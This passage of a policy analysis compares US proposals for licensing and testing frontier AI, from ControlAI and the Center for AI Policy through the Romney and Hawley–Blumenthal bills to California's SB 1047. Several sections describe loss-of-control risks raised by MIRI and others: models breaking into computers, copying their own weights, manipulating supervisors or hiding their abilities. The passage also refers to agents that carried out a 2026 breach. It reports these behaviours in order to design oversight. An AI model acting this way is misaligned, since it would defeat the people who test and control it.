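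The campaign group ControlAI wants a stricter trigger for licensing and some prohibitions that no licence can lift. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences. Developers would need a training licence for any model above a threshold "set at 10^25 FLOP", a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. They would have to file detailed plans for reducing risk, including how they would shut down a system that became too dangerous. Cloud providers and data centres "operating above 10^17 FLOP/s" would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and verify who their customers are. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need an application licence for its declared purposes and sectors. The regulator would automatically approve licence applications that are substantially similar to existing licences and bring no significant gain in ability.

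The compute threshold is very low. About a hundred Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip in 2023, would reach it, and a data centre running at that speed would need more than three years to perform 10^25 operations. The Biden order's interim reporting threshold for clusters was a thousand times higher. ControlAI presumably wants to catch developers who spread one training run over several small sites, but a drafter would have to expect many more licence-holders than the handful of frontier companies.

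The regulator would be an independent commission modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its members would come from both parties and serve staggered terms, and it would collect fees from the companies it oversees. ControlAI would build it from the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a dangerous model shut down. The proposal specifies no fines or prison terms.

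The bans apply even to models below the thresholds. They cover systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, systems that escape their designated environment, systems whose developers cannot make a robust safety case, and AI that improves or develops other AI. Read literally, the last ban would stop much ordinary internal use of models. ControlAI has published a version for Britain with the same bans, and a general one for any country.

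### How a growing developer would climb the tiers

Suppose a company trains four models in turn, using 5 × 10^23, 5 × 10^24, 5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 operations.

Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, a company has no duties for the smallest models. For models in the next tier, it must register a plan and run monthly tests. If a model scores above 80% on a listed benchmark, say in the third month, the company must stop training until it gets Tier 3 permits. Judges have 60 days to decide, and the chips sit idle in the meantime. A company that expects a strong model would therefore apply before it starts training, so for that company the benchmark rule works as pre-approval.

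On compute alone, the third model would be in Tier 2, because the bill sets no compute threshold for Tier 3. But in 2024 a model of that size would probably have been near the frontier and needed a training permit. A few years later, the same model could be well behind the frontier and still beat the old benchmarks, so it would stay in Tier 3 until the agency raised the thresholds. The bill requires a yearly review of the thresholds. The largest model needs the permits as long as it is near the frontier. Because the bill's initial thresholds count only the final training run, a company could stay in a lower tier by shifting compute into earlier runs or a teacher model.

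ControlAI's scheme is easier for the company to predict. The company's first two models need no training licence, though the data centre probably needs a compute licence and the bans apply throughout. The third and fourth models need a training licence before work begins.

| Blueprint | What triggers a heavier duty | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| National registry, 2023 | Size, and ability slightly above GPT-4 | No permission | Registration |
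| FDA-style approval, 2023 | Left to regulators | Notification of large runs | Approval, with outside audit |
| *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023 | Evidence of possible large-scale harm | Development licence, if the risk warrants it | Deployment licence |
| Model bill, 2024 | 10^24 operations, then benchmark scores or closeness to the frontier | Registered plan in Tier 2; hardware and training permits in Tier 3 | Deployment permit in Tier 3 |
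| ControlAI's licences | 10^25 operations | Training licence | Application licence for each use |

### The designs of 2025 and 2026

The Center for AI Policy changed its design within about a year. Its *Model Legislation* (2025) exempted developers that spend less than $1 billion on training, along with makers of narrow AI. It also proposed "permitting based on independent private audits". Auditors would do much of the judging and would have to certify a system's safeguards. A new Frontier AI Administration would review the audits and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

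The announcement describes no training permit, so government approval appears to have moved from before training to before release. The revision would spare small developers the monthly tests and would need fewer expert officials, but the government could no longer refuse a dangerous training run. The $1 billion figure matches Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, though they count all general-purpose AI research and development, so their version would cover more companies.

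Hadfield and Clark's idea has lasted better than the proposed government permits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites their work as one of its largest inspirations. It proposes that competing private bodies write technical standards, test models and audit developers, on the theory that AI agents will let small teams do far more of this work.

A 2026 draft bill in Congress uses a similar structure. Roll Call reported that large frontier developers would have to hire an Independent Verification Organization, licensed through CAISI, to check twice a year whether they were following the law and whether their safety plans were adequate. Violating the audit rules could cost up to $1 million a day. The private organization would report its findings to CAISI, but unlike the Center's auditors, it would not control a permit, so a developer could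 start a training run or release a model between checks without waiting for approval.

Other recent work has also moved away from licensing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, finds an emerging consensus around requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, a requirement at the core of laws or bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. Developers now write blueprints too. OpenAI published one for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, and Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) went through its provisions for Congress two weeks later.

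## Setting up a federal licensing body: the Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework and its bill

The proposals above came from outside government, and most of them either left the choice of agency open or asked for a new one. On 16 April 2024, US senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (a Democrat) and Angus King (an independent) published a two-page framework under which a federal body would license the release of the most powerful models. In December they turned it into a bill that dropped the licence requirement but put the Commerce Department in charge of oversight and gave an official there the power to block a release.

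### Why the senators chose four risks

The framework deals only with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. The senators explained why in a letter to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group, reproduced in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2024). They cited Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who had told a Senate committee that a small group working in secret with powerful enough AI tools could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. They also cited a study in which testers got a language model to produce instructions for a dirty bomb.

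The senators concede in their letter that a dedicated person, especially one with some expertise, can already find much of this information online. They worry that a model gathers it in one place, where someone with no training can get it by asking simple questions. On this view, a model's risk depends on how much it adds to what people can already do, and the senators later tried to turn that into a test in the bill.

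The senators mention disinformation, fraud, bias and job losses but leave them to other proposals, which they say their framework would not displace. They also say that new rules must not keep new companies out of the market.

### Notice before training, a licence before release

The text of the framework is in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, marks the document as enacted, but it was only a proposal. The framework would cover models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and are either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators took the 10^26 threshold from President Biden's executive order and wanted officials to re-examine it regularly. They did not adopt the order's lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological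 data, so the framework would not cover a specialised biology model trained with 10^25 operations, even if the model could help someone make a weapon.

The duties fall at three stages:

- **Hardware.** Companies that sell or rent very large amounts of computing power for AI would report large purchases or use to the oversight body. They would also have to check who their customers are, particularly foreign ones.
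- **Development.** A developer would notify the oversight body before starting a training run. It would have to build in safeguards against the four risks and meet cybersecurity standards that protect the model from leaks and theft. The body could also require reports on these measures.
- **Deployment.** Before release, the developer would go through an evaluation and obtain a licence. The evaluation could consider only whether the model has sufficient safeguards against the four risks.

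A developer would not need permission to train. The framework sets no waiting period after the notice and gives the oversight body no power to stop the run. It also does not specify what the notice must contain. The notice would still have some use, because officials would know a model was coming and could line up reviewers. Reports from hardware suppliers would give officials a second way to learn of a run if the developer did not report it.

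The licence would come in tiers that determine how widely the developer can share the model. The senators give examples of these tiers but do not define them. A low-risk model could be licensed for open-source release, which lets anyone download it. A riskier one could be licensed only for vetted customers or for limited public use. The framework does not describe a tier that bars release altogether, though a developer that failed the evaluation would presumably get no licence.

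Tiers let officials approve a model for limited use, rather than only approve or reject it. If a model could provide a worrying amount of information about viruses, they could let drug companies use it under contract and forbid the developer to publish the weights. The framework does not define a low risk or a vetted customer, or specify whether a developer needs a new licence to move up a tier, so a drafter would have to add these rules to enact it. It also does not cover a developer's own use of a model before release.

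### Four possible homes for the licensing body

The senators offered four candidates for the oversight body and did not rank them.

The first is a new coordinating body modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments that reviews foreign purchases of American companies for threats to national security. The senators say it could draw on experts in each risk and keep the departments coordinated. CFIUS also offers a precedent for secrecy, since it handles confidential business information in every case. However, most members of the new body would have other jobs. A close copy would also have little power to refuse approval, because CFIUS can negotiate conditions but only the president can block a deal.

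The second is the Commerce Department, which already has two relevant agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards, and the Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of sensitive technology, including advanced chips. Commerce is therefore the quickest place to start. But its mission also includes promoting American business, so a licensing office there might face pressure to approve applications.

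The Energy Department, the third candidate, has the national laboratories, long experience with very large computers, and staff used to handling classified nuclear data. These are advantages in testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon, because outside testers may not be allowed to know the correct answers. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal later chose this department for their own bill, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

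The last option is a new agency, which the senators justify by arguing that no existing agency's remit neatly covers the risks of frontier models. It would have a single mission but would start without staff, laboratories or security clearances, so it would probably take the longest to make its first decision.

The senators wanted whichever body Congress chose to have skilled AI scientists and engineers, as well as specialists in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security. Other agencies could lend it the security specialists.

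### What the December bill changed

On 19 December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill combines two of the four options. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department under a new, Senate-confirmed Under Secretary. Eight agencies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, would each lend the Office at least one employee for at least a year. The Office could also hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil-service rules on appointment and pay, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff.

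The bill authorises $50 million and does not say for how long. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would give CAISI $100 million a year for three years, though CAISI would mainly write voluntary guidelines and evaluate models. If US frontier firms make 20 to 40 covered releases a year and each review takes 90 days, the Office would have five to ten reviews open at any time.

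| | Framework, April 2024 | Bill, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same four and radiological |
| Hardware | Suppliers report large purchases and use, and vet customers | Suppliers vet foreign customers and flag suspicious ones; owners report large data centres |
| Before training | Notice to the oversight body | No notice |
| During development | Safeguards and cybersecurity | Mandatory standards for safety testing and cybersecurity, with reports |
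| Before release | Evaluation and a tiered licence | Developer's own evaluation, then notice; the Office may review and prohibit |
| Time limit for review | None given | 90 days |
| Penalties | None given | Fines of up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for defying a prohibition |

The largest loss is advance notice of training. Officials would know where the big data centres were and who owned them, but not what a developer was training there.

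The bill does keep duties during development. The Office would issue standards for red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would develop or choose standards for protecting weights. But a flaw in the definitions may undercut both sets of standards. A model is "covered" only if it is "accessible to users in the United States". A model in training has no users, so on a strict reading the security standards might not apply to it until release. The sponsors probably did not intend this, since their definition of a developer includes anyone taking steps to start a training run. The bill should instead say "intended for users" or leave the condition out.

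The definition of a developer also includes anyone who fine-tunes a covered model. A small company that adapted a published model of this size would therefore seem to need its own evaluation before offering it to customers. The bill does not exempt small changes or specify when an updated model counts as a new one.

### How the Office would refuse a release

The Under Secretary would have a year from enactment to design an evaluation of whether a model increases the five risks above a baseline. The bill defines the baseline as a person's ability to create such a threat without access to a covered frontier model. Information that anyone can find online therefore does not count against the model, which follows the argument in the senators' letter. The test also gets easier to pass as smaller models improve, because anything a person can do with a model trained on less than 10^26 operations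 becomes part of the baseline. The bill leaves the Office to decide how far above the baseline is too far, in standardised scoring rubrics that it would have to send to Congress.

The developer would run the evaluation itself and send the results with a written notice. The sponsors call this a "take-home test" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office. The Under Secretary could then choose whether to open a review, which would have to end within 90 days of the Office accepting the notice. The reviewers would score the results, request any further material they needed, and check that the developer had followed the rest of the law.

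To prohibit the release, the Under Secretary would have to determine that the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. The Under Secretary would also have to notify the developer of the decision within five days after the review ends, and would apparently lose the power to prohibit the release by missing that deadline. The developer would receive an explanation and could request a second review, which the Office must finish within 90 days, and appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has another 90 days. A company that used both in turn could wait about nine months for a final answer.

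The sponsors say the bill ensures a "presumption of approval". The phrase does not appear in the bill, but the procedure has that effect. An official must make a case against the model, the developer does not have to prove it safe, and the release goes ahead if the Office does nothing.

The bill also leaves open whether a developer must wait for the review. It gives the Office a 90-day deadline, but it bans deployment only of a model that the Under Secretary has already prohibited, so a company could release a model the day after filing its results. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported instead that developers would have to give the Office a 90-day window. The Secretary could probably close this gap, because the bill allows regulations that set timelines for the developer's duties. Without them, a late prohibition might still force a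 company to shut off a paid service, but it could not recall published weights. The bill would have created a true pre-approval scheme if it had forbidden release until the review period ended.

Dropping the tiers made the decision cruder. The bill counts any access outside the developer's custody as deployment, so a prohibition would also stop a small trial with vetted customers. The Office has no express power to approve a release with conditions, although it could hint in its technical feedback at what would pass the second time. It also could not reopen a case on its own if someone discovered a new danger after release.

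Like the Center for AI Policy's model bill, this bill gives developers a reason not to file if they expect a refusal. Knowingly releasing a prohibited model carries up to ten years in prison, while a developer that never sends a notice faces only the daily fine, which totals at most $365 million a year.

The Office would have a firmer power to refuse than HHS has in its pathogen review, but its review would be narrower. It would not weigh a model's benefits or consider whether a less dangerous model would serve the same purpose.

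### MIRI's objection and the sponsors' answer

The senators invited comments on the framework until 17 May 2024, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Jack Reed's office. On the last day, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) submitted a response. MIRI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, sees a significant chance that smarter-than-human AI will threaten humanity's existence. Its letter, *Re: Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), calls the framework "an excellent first step" but objects that it covers only misuse, in which a person uses a model for a harmful purpose.

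MIRI wanted the framework to cover loss of control as well. A model might break into other computers to get resources, copy its own weights to a less secure place, or manipulate the people supervising it, even when its users are well-meaning and competent. This could happen during training or internal testing, so a check before release would come too late. MIRI therefore asked for tests of autonomous behaviour from the training stage onward, and for security measures to prevent a model from escaping as well as being stolen.

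It admitted that such tests are hard to design. To test for misuse, developers can ask experts which actions are most dangerous and then check whether a person can carry them out with the model's help. A test of autonomy has to establish everything the model can do, and MIRI says nobody yet knows how to measure whether testers have succeeded. This is a serious problem for a licensing law, because an official cannot fairly refuse a licence based on a test that nobody trusts. It is a weaker objection to a law that requires testing and reporting of the results.

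The sponsors do not appear to have replied in public, but their bill bars the Under Secretary from requiring the evaluation to test for any risk outside the five. The Office could study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" and report on them to Congress every two years, but a developer would not have to test whether its model resisted human control. Romney's public statements narrowed too. In April he spoke of risks to "national security and our humanity at large", but in the December version of the same sentence he mentioned only national security.

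The two kinds of risk overlap more than this suggests. A model that can break into computer systems poses a cyber risk whether or not a person tells it to. If the evaluation had applied to unreleased models, it would probably have detected the hacking ability of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, but it would not have measured how readily they used that ability without instructions.

The bill also went against MIRI on three smaller points:

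- **The compute threshold.** MIRI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given ability halves about every eight months, and wanted the regulator to be able to lower the threshold quickly. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 could match a 10^26 model of April 2024 with about 6 × 10^24 operations. Under the bill, the Secretary could only recommend changes to Congress, at least once every two years.
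- **Outside audits.** MIRI wrote that AI labs should not be "grading their own homework". Under the bill the government would write the test and mark it, but the developer would take it unsupervised.
- **Safety training.** MIRI warned that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, so officials should judge an openly released model as if it had none. The bill leaves this to whoever designs the evaluation.

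Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the bill. MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* describes it as a safeguard against the "misuse and misalignment" of frontier models, but the sponsors left out misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The group's president, Brad Carson, hoped the bill would be a starting point for the next Congress.

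### What became of the bill

The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day the sponsors introduced it. FYI's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, a page from the American Institute of Physics' science-policy service, lists no other action. The bill lapsed fifteen days later, when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, and Romney left the Senate the same day. The sponsors can hardly have expected a vote in so little time. Romney had called the bill a starting point for Congress and the incoming administration.

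Nobody appears to have reintroduced the bill. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) does not include it in its September 2026 list of AI bills. The "revived" safety bill on that list is a different one, which Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar first introduced in 2023.

Other lawmakers have since proposed several of the same elements. The House's Frontier Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. In September 2026, Thune, Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary send in government auditors and demand proof that developers take reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). They were also considering a role for federal courts when the government wants to block a release.

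Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee when it received Romney's bill, published her own framework on 7 October 2026. The framework would require independent audits before release, and its list of catastrophic risks includes loss of human control and agents that escape their test environments (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). This is close to what MIRI asked for in 2024. Democrats won the Senate in November by 56 seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Cantwell may chair the committee again from January.

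## Making government testing a condition of release: the Hawley–Blumenthal proposals

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, have twice proposed federal oversight of frontier developers. In September 2023, seven months before the Romney group's framework, they called for a licence requirement. Two years later they introduced a bill that would require government testing instead. Under that bill the government runs the tests but gets no clear power to act on the results, whereas Romney's bill left the testing to developers and let an official block a release.

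### The licence the senators proposed in 2023

Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, announced their framework on 8 September 2023. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

The text from Sen. Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance, and reporting of harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strong conflict-of-interest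 rules.

The framework would license developers. An examiner would check that the company has a testing programme, but no model would have to reach a particular score. The framework does not specify whether a company would need the licence to train a model, to release one or to operate at all.

Licensing was one of five parts of the senators' proposal. The others would let people sue AI companies for harm, restrict exports of advanced models to China and Russia, require disclosures about training data and safety, and protect consumers and children. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, noted that its director had told a House committee that June that the country might need an agency to license AI software. The senators do not appear to have turned the licensing proposal into a bill.

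### What the 2025 bill requires

On 29 September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. It covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, and anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce.

Section 4 requires these developers to "participate in the program", an evaluation programme at the Energy Department. They must also give the Secretary of Energy, on request, whatever material the programme needs. This may include:

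- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- the model weights
- the "interface engine" or other software that puts the model to use
- detailed information about its training and architecture

With these materials, the department could run the model itself rather than rely on the developer's account. The bill contains no rules on how the department must protect them, although keeping the weights in a government laboratory would create another copy that someone could steal.

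A developer that has not met these duties may not deploy the system, and publishing the weights counts as deployment. The fine for breaking the duties or the ban is at least $1 million a day, which was the maximum daily fine under Romney's bill. But S. 2938 has no prison terms, and it does not specify who would impose the fine.

Section 5 gives the Energy Department 90 days to set up the programme. The Commerce Department's CAISI already tests frontier models, but developers take part voluntarily. The Energy Department would test models in classified conditions. Its red teams would be as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and its jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's refusals) would be at least as strong as those it expects in the real world. Where feasible, it would also arrange independent assessments. It would give each participating developer a formal report on the risks found and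 recommend ways to contain them.

The bill sets no start date for its deployment ban, so the ban would apply from enactment, up to 90 days before there was a programme to join. It does not exempt models already on sale. It also authorises no money and no special hiring powers, both of which Romney's bill provided.

The programme would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", including weaponisation by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, loss of control, and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people running it. MIRI had asked Romney's group to cover loss of control, and this bill does. Its definition of loss of control is very wide and counts any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which would include a chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French. The list of incidents also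 includes a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, which no red team could measure before a model is in use.

### Does a model have to pass?

Press accounts disagree on whether the bill would require government approval before deployment. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a developer could not deploy a model until it met "the bill's required safety criteria", and described the fine as a penalty for operating without government clearance. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) also reported that developers would submit their models for testing and approval. But Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* reported only that developers could not deploy until they complied with the programme's requirements, and FedScoop reported only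 that they would have to submit product information first.

The bill's text supports the accounts in Axios and FedScoop. Section 4(b) forbids deployment "unless that person is in compliance with subsection (a)", and subsection (a) only requires developers to take part in the testing program and hand over material. Permission to deploy therefore depends on whether the developer has cooperated. The bill sets no safety criteria or pass mark, and it does not give the Secretary power to refuse a release. The containment measures in section 5 are "recommended".

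The bill requires developers to take part in testing but lets them release a model whatever the tests find. Suppose a developer hands over everything the department requests, and the red team gets past the model's refusals within an hour, obtains usable help with an attack on a power grid, and catches the model hiding what it can do. The department sends the developer a damning report and recommends keeping the model off the market. The developer can still release it the next morning without breaking this law. The department could warn Congress, but the bill does not let it issue an emergency order, as some bills of 2026 would. A developer that refuses to hand over its training data, however, may not release its model, even a harmless one, and owes at least $1 million a day for as long as it refuses.

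The proposed duty is mandatory testing. It is even lighter than the rule for toys, because a toy maker cannot certify a toy that fails its laboratory test.

The department could still delay a release in practice, because the bill does not define participation, set a deadline for finishing the tests, or provide for an appeal. A Secretary who disliked a model could keep requesting material, and the developer would be out of compliance until it answered each request. The developer might argue in court that the programme did not need the material, but that would also take time. Because there is no deadline, a developer that had answered every request might also claim the right to release its model before the tests were over.

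To require pre-approval, the bill would have to forbid deployment until the Secretary had made a written finding on the model's safety. It would also need a standard for that finding, a deadline and a way to appeal.

### Models that the developer keeps to itself

MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), written in a personal capacity, strongly supports the bill but describes it as a shortcoming that developers would not have to disclose anything before they begin training a model or use it internally.

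The bill may go a little further than this suggests, because the duty to take part does not depend on release. A person can become a covered developer by "taking steps to initiate a training run", so a company that refused a request about an unreleased model might face the daily fine. But the bill defines a covered system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model still in training may fall outside the definition. A model built only for a company's own research may also not count as being for use in commerce.

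The larger problem is that no developer has to tell the Secretary that an unreleased model exists, and he can request only what he knows about. OpenAI would have had no duty to report the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach. A requirement to notify the department before a training run would fix this, and Romney's original framework had one.

### A plan for Congress and a fixed threshold

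The bill leaves the decision on licensing to a later Congress. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation, based on the test results, for permanent federal oversight, and update it every year. The recommendation would have to cover standards, certification and licensing requirements, proposals for automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and any new office, agency or funding the permanent system would need.

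If the programme started on day 90, the department would have about nine months of testing before the first plan was due. At the earlier estimate of 20 to 40 covered releases a year, it might test 15 to 30 models. That is probably enough to learn whether the tests work, but not whether a licence would prevent accidents. Congress would not have to vote on the plan, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

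The department would also have to develop options in case "artificial superintelligence" seemed likely to arise. The bill defines this as AI that can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad objectives, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. The options could include "potential nationalization", a government takeover of the development of such systems, though the bill would authorise only the study of this idea.

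The Secretary could redefine the covered systems by rule, for example by spending or dangerous capability instead of compute. The rule would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which requires passage by both chambers and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. This is the only approval decision in the bill. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the clause as a way to keep the trigger up to date while Congress decides when to change it.

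The clause would stop officials from extending the law to small companies on their own, but it would also make the threshold very hard to raise or lower. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, and MIRI used that rate in its comments on Romney's framework. If the rate holds, a developer at the end of the seven years could match a 10^26-operation model from the law's first day with about 7 × 10^22 operations. Cheaper chips would also bring many more companies over the 10^26 line. The Secretary could neither cover that developer nor exempt those companies without Congress. A drafter could reverse the default, so that a new definition takes effect unless Congress votes against it within a set period.

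### What changed between the two texts

| | Framework, September 2023 | Bill, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Makers of models like GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses | Makers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Overseer | New independent body with conflict-of-interest rules | Energy Department, with no such rules |
| Condition | Licence for companies with four safety programmes | Taking part in testing and handing over material |
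| Who tests | The developer | The department, with outside assessors where feasible |
| Harm after release | Incident reports and a public database | No reporting duty |
| Lawsuits | Private right to sue | None |

GPT-4, the framework's example, probably took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the bill would not have covered it. The bill also dropped facial recognition. The right to sue moved to a separate bill, the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin the day after S. 2938.

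The loss of incident reporting weakens the bill, since a model's dangers often become clear only in use. Biometric Update cites Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who wants lawmakers to pair testing before release with reports of harm afterwards. The bill improves on the 2023 framework by having the government examine the models itself. Under the framework, the oversight body could have audited a company's programmes without ever running its model.

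### Supporters and critics

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had welcomed Romney's bill, also backed this one. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* emphasises the bill's tests for weaponisation and loss of control. MIRI's author values the bill chiefly because it would set a precedent for compulsory evaluation and build up a staff who can assess frontier models.

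Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued that complying would take time and resources away from keeping America ahead in AI. It quoted Dean Ball, co-author of the paper on regulating companies, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". This overstates the bill, which contains no veto, but it more fairly describes what the programme might become, given the open-ended requests for material and the plan for a permanent regime that could include licences.

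### Which later drafts absorbed the bill

The bill has not left the Senate Commerce Committee. LegisLetter lists cosponsors from only Connecticut and Tennessee, and only one of them sits on the 28-member committee. The Tennessee cosponsor is presumably Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who included the programme in her own, much larger AI bill.

Blackburn released a discussion draft of that bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, on 18 March 2026. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a title that sets up an Energy Department programme of the same name and bars deployment until the developer "has complied with program requirements", so compliance would still be enough. The rest of the draft covers children's safety, copyright, political bias and much else, which gives opponents many more reasons to vote against it. Ball's think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation,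 attacked the draft in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), partly because of the Energy Department's study of nationalisation.

A House bill called the ATOMIC Act would apply the same structure to nuclear risks alone. The bill, from Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, would have the Energy Department's laboratories test whether a model could produce sensitive nuclear information. This narrower scope suits the department, which has far more expertise in nuclear weapons than in labour markets. The bill would cover companies that spent at least $2 billion on AI development over the previous five years, and it would protect trade secrets, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*. The programme would last seven years, with annual reports to Congress.

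After the Hugging Face breach, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November election. Reuters reported that Senate Majority Leader Thune was negotiating a rival bill with Cruz and Klobuchar that would put testing in the Commerce Department and stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Those talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

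By then, Hawley's emphasis had shifted to liability. At a hearing on 30 September, he called for laws that would make companies liable, in some cases criminally, for what their agents do, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported. At the same hearing, Blumenthal dismissed the White House's voluntary safety pledge as unenforceable, according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026).

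S. 2938 will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Blumenthal will then be in the majority and Hawley in the minority. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants "robust third-party evaluation requirements" in the next Congress. Those requirements would give much of the testing to private evaluators instead of the Energy Department.

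## Requiring a safety protocol before training: California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required a developer to have protection against theft, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol before training a very large model. Neither of the Senate bills clearly required a developer to do anything before training. The state legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

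Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its official sponsors were the advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

### The models and harms it covered

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor covered a new model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The company that did the fine-tuning then took on the developer's duties.

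From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the two compute figures every year. It could not have changed the dollar figures, which would have risen only with inflation.

Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it
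- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it
- other harms to public safety of comparable severity

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

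The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but objected to the $500 million damage threshold, which it thought testers would struggle to apply. The objection is a good one, because a tester can find out whether a model can break into a power company's network, but not whether the damage would come to $400 million or $600 million.

### What a developer had to do, and when

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers such as foreign intelligence services. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under its control.

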